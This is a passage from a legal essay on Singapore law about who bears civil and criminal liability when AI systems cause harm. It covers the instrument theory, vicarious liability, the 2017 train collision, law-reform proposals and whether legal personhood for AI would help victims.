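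Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, reply that a child is still a person, and must understand enough to consent to the role. Software cannot be a legal agent unless the law first makes it a person. But they think this does not matter, because the law can treat software as its user's instrument. They borrow an American illustration in which a man trains his dog to fetch beer from the local shop and pays for it later. The man owes for the beer, although nobody would call the dog his legal agent. Courts have treated vending machines and car park ticket machines the same way.

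This answers much of Phua's argument about contracts. The software does not need to consent to anything or owe any duties, because the user makes the contract. Seng and Tan apply the idea to automatic bidding on eBay. A user who enters the wrong maximum bid bears the loss, but if the software malfunctions, the loss falls on eBay, which builds and runs it.

The instrument theory is less satisfactory for accidents. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong. Seng and Tan would instead make the user of an AI system liable for the user's own carelessness in choosing, testing, operating or monitoring it. They say, correctly, that the victim has to prove fault either way, but whose fault must be proved is different. A patient hurt by a careless nurse does not have to show that the hospital was careless too. If the hospital replaced the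 nurse with software, the patient would have to show that the hospital itself was careless, and could end up with weaker rights.

This gap is real, and it is perhaps the best reason to want something like personhood. But Parliament could fix it more simply by attributing the system's conduct to the hospital and asking whether that conduct would have been negligent in a human. Rivers came close to this when he held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot said.

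### Criminal liability

People want more than compensation after a serious accident. In 2017 a Singapore train in automatic mode hit a stationary one and injured 38 people. Investigators found no human error. The collision happened because a protective software feature was unexpectedly disabled. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021) mentions the collision and considers whom, if anyone, the state should prosecute when an AI system causes harm. The academy's Law Reform Committee published the report. Chik sat on that committee from 2006 to 2011 but was not on the subcommittee responsible for the report.

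Deliberate crime is the easy case, since a person who uses a robot to hurt someone is guilty much as if he had used a knife. For unintended harm, the Penal Code punishes rash or negligent acts that cause death or grievous hurt. A prosecutor must then prove what a reasonable person would have done, which is hard when nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care with a new technology.

The committee considered making the AI system a legal person so that it could be convicted. Prosecutors would then have less need to look "under the bonnet" for the faulty component and the person responsible for it. A penalty might also hurt whoever profited from the system, as a fine on a company hurts its shareholders. The committee found the arguments against this more compelling. It could not see how punishing a system would deter it, thought that other laws could be used against the people responsible,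 and worried that those people would shift the blame onto the machine.

It limited this conclusion to the technology of the time, and added that its view might change as systems approached general intelligence. In 2021 it understood experts to think that general intelligence was at least two decades away. That forecast now looks too long, so the reservation matters more than it did then.

The committee considered two alternatives without endorsing either. In 2018 the Penal Code Review Committee had outlined two offences, each punishable by up to a year in prison and a S$5,000 fine. One would punish people who made or used a computer program so rashly or negligently that it endangered life. The other would punish anyone with control of a harmful program who knowingly failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The Review Committee thought it premature to legislate, partly because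 no other country had.

The other model was workplace safety law, which the committee suggested for cases where an AI system kills or seriously injures someone and no individual is to blame. The law would name a company and require it to take all reasonably practicable precautions. Prosecutors would have to show an apparent breach, but not exactly how it led to the harm, and the company would then have to show that it had taken those precautions. The committee thought this burden heavy and would keep it for exceptional risks.

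### Which of the gaps could personhood fill?

Where no human or company is liable, personhood would at least give Z a defendant, because Alice's agent could owe damages. But if Parliament were willing to make the agent liable without fault, it could just as easily do the same to Company Y, which is more likely to have money. Parliament might also do neither. The law already leaves victims to bear some losses when everyone has been careful, and it is not obvious that AI accidents should always be different.

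Personhood looks more useful where someone is liable but the victim cannot identify them or prove the case. Z could sue the agent and leave the developer, Company Y and the tool supplier to argue among themselves. As Seng and Tan point out, a court would still need to understand the algorithm, and it is hard to see how anyone could get documents from software without a human's help. A named company could serve equally well as the single defendant. UK law reformers proposed this for self-driving vehicles. One identified entity would vouch for each system's safety and would need enough money to organise a recall. IMDA's group suggested other aids for claimants, including compulsory record-keeping, legal presumptions in their favour and a cheaper forum for consumer disputes.

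Legal personhood would help a victim get paid only if somebody also gave the AI person assets, which asset partitioning would then protect. Seng and Tan make the same point about companies, whose published share capital helps outsiders decide whether to ask for security before dealing with them.

Singapore already provides for harm caused by self-driving vehicles without making them legal persons. Anyone who tests or uses one must have liability insurance or put up security. In May 2026 the Ministry of Transport began consulting on fuller rules, including on compensation and insurance. IMDA's group left the question of insurance for AI agents for later study.
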